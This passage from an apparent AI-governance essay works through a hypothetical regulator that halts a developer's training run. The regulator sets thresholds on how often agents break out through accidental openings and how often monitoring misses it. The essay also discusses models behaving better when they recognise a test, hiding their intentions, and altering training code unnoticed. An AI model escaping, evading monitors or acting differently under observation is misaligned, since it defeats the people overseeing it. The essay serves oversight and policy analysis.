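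**The thresholds.** For the second scenario, Tarn estimates that its agents will come across an accidental opening to the outside world 20 times a year. To cause serious damage, an agent has to go through the opening, Tarn's monitoring has to miss it, and the intrusion has to cost more than $500 million. Experts put the chance of the last step at 1 in 50. If *b* is the share of openings that agents go through and *m* is the share of break-outs that the monitoring misses, then:

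annual risk ≈ 20 × *b* × *m* × 1/50 = 0.4 × *b* × *m*

To keep this at or below 0.001, *b* × *m* can be no more than 0.0025. The regulator publishes the resulting thresholds before training starts.

| Share of openings the agent goes through | Share of break-outs the monitoring may miss |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 25% |
| Up to 5% | 5% |
| Up to 10% | 2.5% |
| More than 10% | Training stops, however good the monitoring is |

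**The review.** The regulator's staff run the tests. They have the same access as Tarn's employees, own no shares in any AI company, and are paid from a levy on all five developers. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows why testers should be independent of the developer. The night before the launch, a senior engineer at the company that made the boosters opposed it, but he dropped his objection after his boss told him to put on his "management hat".

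The reviewers hide some of the openings among ordinary training tasks because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. They also allow for chance by using the highest rate reasonably consistent with each result (the upper 95 percent confidence limit).

| | After a quarter of the training | After half of the training |
|---|---|---|
| Break-outs in 200 trials | 2 | 12 |
| Highest consistent rate | 3.1% | 9.6% |
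| Staged break-outs missed by monitoring, out of 100 | 1 | 4 |
| Highest consistent rate | 4.7% | 9% |
| Estimated annual risk | About 1 in 1,700 | About 1 in 290 |
| Decision | Continue | Halt |

Tarn would probably object to the halt, because the rates observed at the halfway point, 6 percent and 4 percent, give a risk just under 1 in 1,000. The reviewers would answer that 100 staged break-outs are too few to rely on the 4 percent, and that everyone had agreed on the method before seeing the results. Without that agreement, the two sides would be arguing about statistics while expensive computers stood idle.

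The regulator's director orders the halt, and Tarn's board can't overrule it. If the director hasn't decided within five days of a checkpoint, the run stays paused. Tarn saves the half-trained model, so the halt is easy to reverse. The run can resume only if the model passes new tests that Tarn hasn't used for retraining.

**Monitoring and review.** If Tarn later resumes and finishes the run, the model must pass another gate before internal use and one before release, where the reviewers examine the hospital scenario. Monitoring continues after release. Every approval expires after six months, or immediately if an incident shows that one of the estimates was wrong. Tarn can ask for different thresholds, but only for its next training run.

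The experts' estimate of 1 in 50 is the least reliable number. If the true figure were 1 in 10, the risk at the first checkpoint would have been about 1 in 350, and Tarn should have stopped there. The reviewers should also publish the result under pessimistic assumptions, so that outsiders can see which guess the decision depended on.

The third scenario needs a different kind of rule, because the harm might be irreversible. Suppose the assembly accepts a chance of only one in a million per year. Even without a single failure, it would take about three million independent trials to show that a failure rate was that low, and a model that hid its intentions could pass them all. The regulator therefore lets Tarn continue only while the model lacks an ability it would need to cause that harm, such as changing training code without the reviewers noticing. Once the model has that ability, Tarn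 must stop until it can show that the model is safe despite having it. Campos and colleagues call the methods for showing this "assurance processes", and acknowledged in early 2025 that none yet offered strong guarantees for language models. The stop could therefore last for years and delay medicines and other benefits, which the assembly would have to consider when it set the limit.

### Speed

In the SPICE project, eleven months passed between the panel's review and the cancellation of the balloon test. In autumn 2026 Google released four models in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis.

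Campos and colleagues propose doing most of the risk management work before the final training run, when there is still time to build safeguards and less pressure from a release date. Developers can predict which thresholds a model will probably cross by using scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. A company could adopt this timetable voluntarily, or a regulator could require it.

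Some evidence suggests that preparation makes fast decisions possible. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days on a network it had spent months building. OpenAI had defined its Critical level in advance, and it restricted Astra within a day of suspecting that the model had reached that level. However, OpenAI was applying its own rules, and AISI had no power to delay the release. Neither case shows that an outside body could approve every stage of a training run this quickly. Preparation also goes out of date, and AISI now needs a network that Astra can't always break into.

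Public deliberation is slower, but an assembly doesn't have to meet for every model. Its decision about acceptable risk could apply for a year, however many models Google released in that time.

### Competition

If Tarn halts and its four rivals continue, four fifths of the permitted risk remains, and some of Tarn's customers may move to a less careful company. Boulanin and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem and want governments to agree on minimum standards that apply to everyone. They cite reports that Google and Anthropic released their own products sooner because of ChatGPT.

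The United States and China could impose such standards on most of the leading developers. The EU can impose them on any company that wants to sell there, including Meta, which refused to sign the voluntary code. A common regulator would be especially useful in what Brundage calls a Stag Hunt, because each company could see that its rivals had to pass the same gates.

The evidence that this works is limited. The US government's interventions of 2026 restrained both Anthropic and OpenAI, so one government can hold back competing companies. But national rules can disappear quickly. The Trump administration revoked the previous president's executive order on AI safety immediately after taking office in 2025. There is also no evidence yet that the United States and China would enforce a common limit. Until they do, a halt in one country may mainly help companies in the other, although it still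 prevents whatever harm the halted model would have done.

### Secrecy

RRI depends on openness, which can spread dangerous knowledge. Representatives of AI companies told Boulanin and colleagues that publishing their test methods could show people how to get around the safeguards. The representatives preferred to share such information with each other and with government agencies.

Boulanin and colleagues recommend letting vetted outsiders test models with the safety restrictions removed. Researchers can also publish a general finding and leave out the dangerous details, as one team did after studying how AI for drug discovery could be misused. Companies can arrange both voluntarily, or a government could require both. A government could also give an independent body the final say over what stays secret, because a company may also want to hide things that are merely embarrassing.

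This remedy has the best evidence. The outside testing of OpenAI's monitoring contributed to at least one fix and produced a public report. AISI published the success rates of the two Astra models without giving readers a method of attack.

But vetting has its own drawbacks. Boulanin and colleagues point out that experts with security clearance may not be allowed to use what they know, and that companies' terms of service often prevent independent researchers from testing models. Confidential testing is also much better at finding faults than at helping the public judge a company. Under terms like Transluce's, Tarn's assembly would not be told anything about models that the company used only internally.

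### Leverage

RRI has worked best where public funders could withhold money, as EPSRC did with the balloon. Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede that dual-use policy also relies largely on government research grants, which the main AI developers don't need.

Governments can instead cut companies off from their customers, which is a stronger power than any EPSRC had. But the EU has not yet used it, and the US government acted without published criteria, so there is little evidence that the threat makes companies more careful.

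Lawmakers or stock exchanges could also extend companies' audit duties to the risks that their AI models pose to society. Campos and colleagues note that companies listed on the US stock market must have outsiders audit their accounts, and that the New York Stock Exchange also requires an internal audit function. The extended duties would apply only to companies that sell shares to the public, and an auditor can report a problem but can't stop a training run.

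None of these levers clearly covers training, the stage at which Tarn's regulator ordered its halt. A company can't lose sales of a model it isn't selling yet, and the EU's research exemption may also protect the company. The most direct remedy would be a law requiring a permit for the largest training runs and allowing regulators to suspend the permit at each checkpoint. The EU's AI Act contains no such requirement, and the US executive order of June 2026 explicitly disclaimed one.
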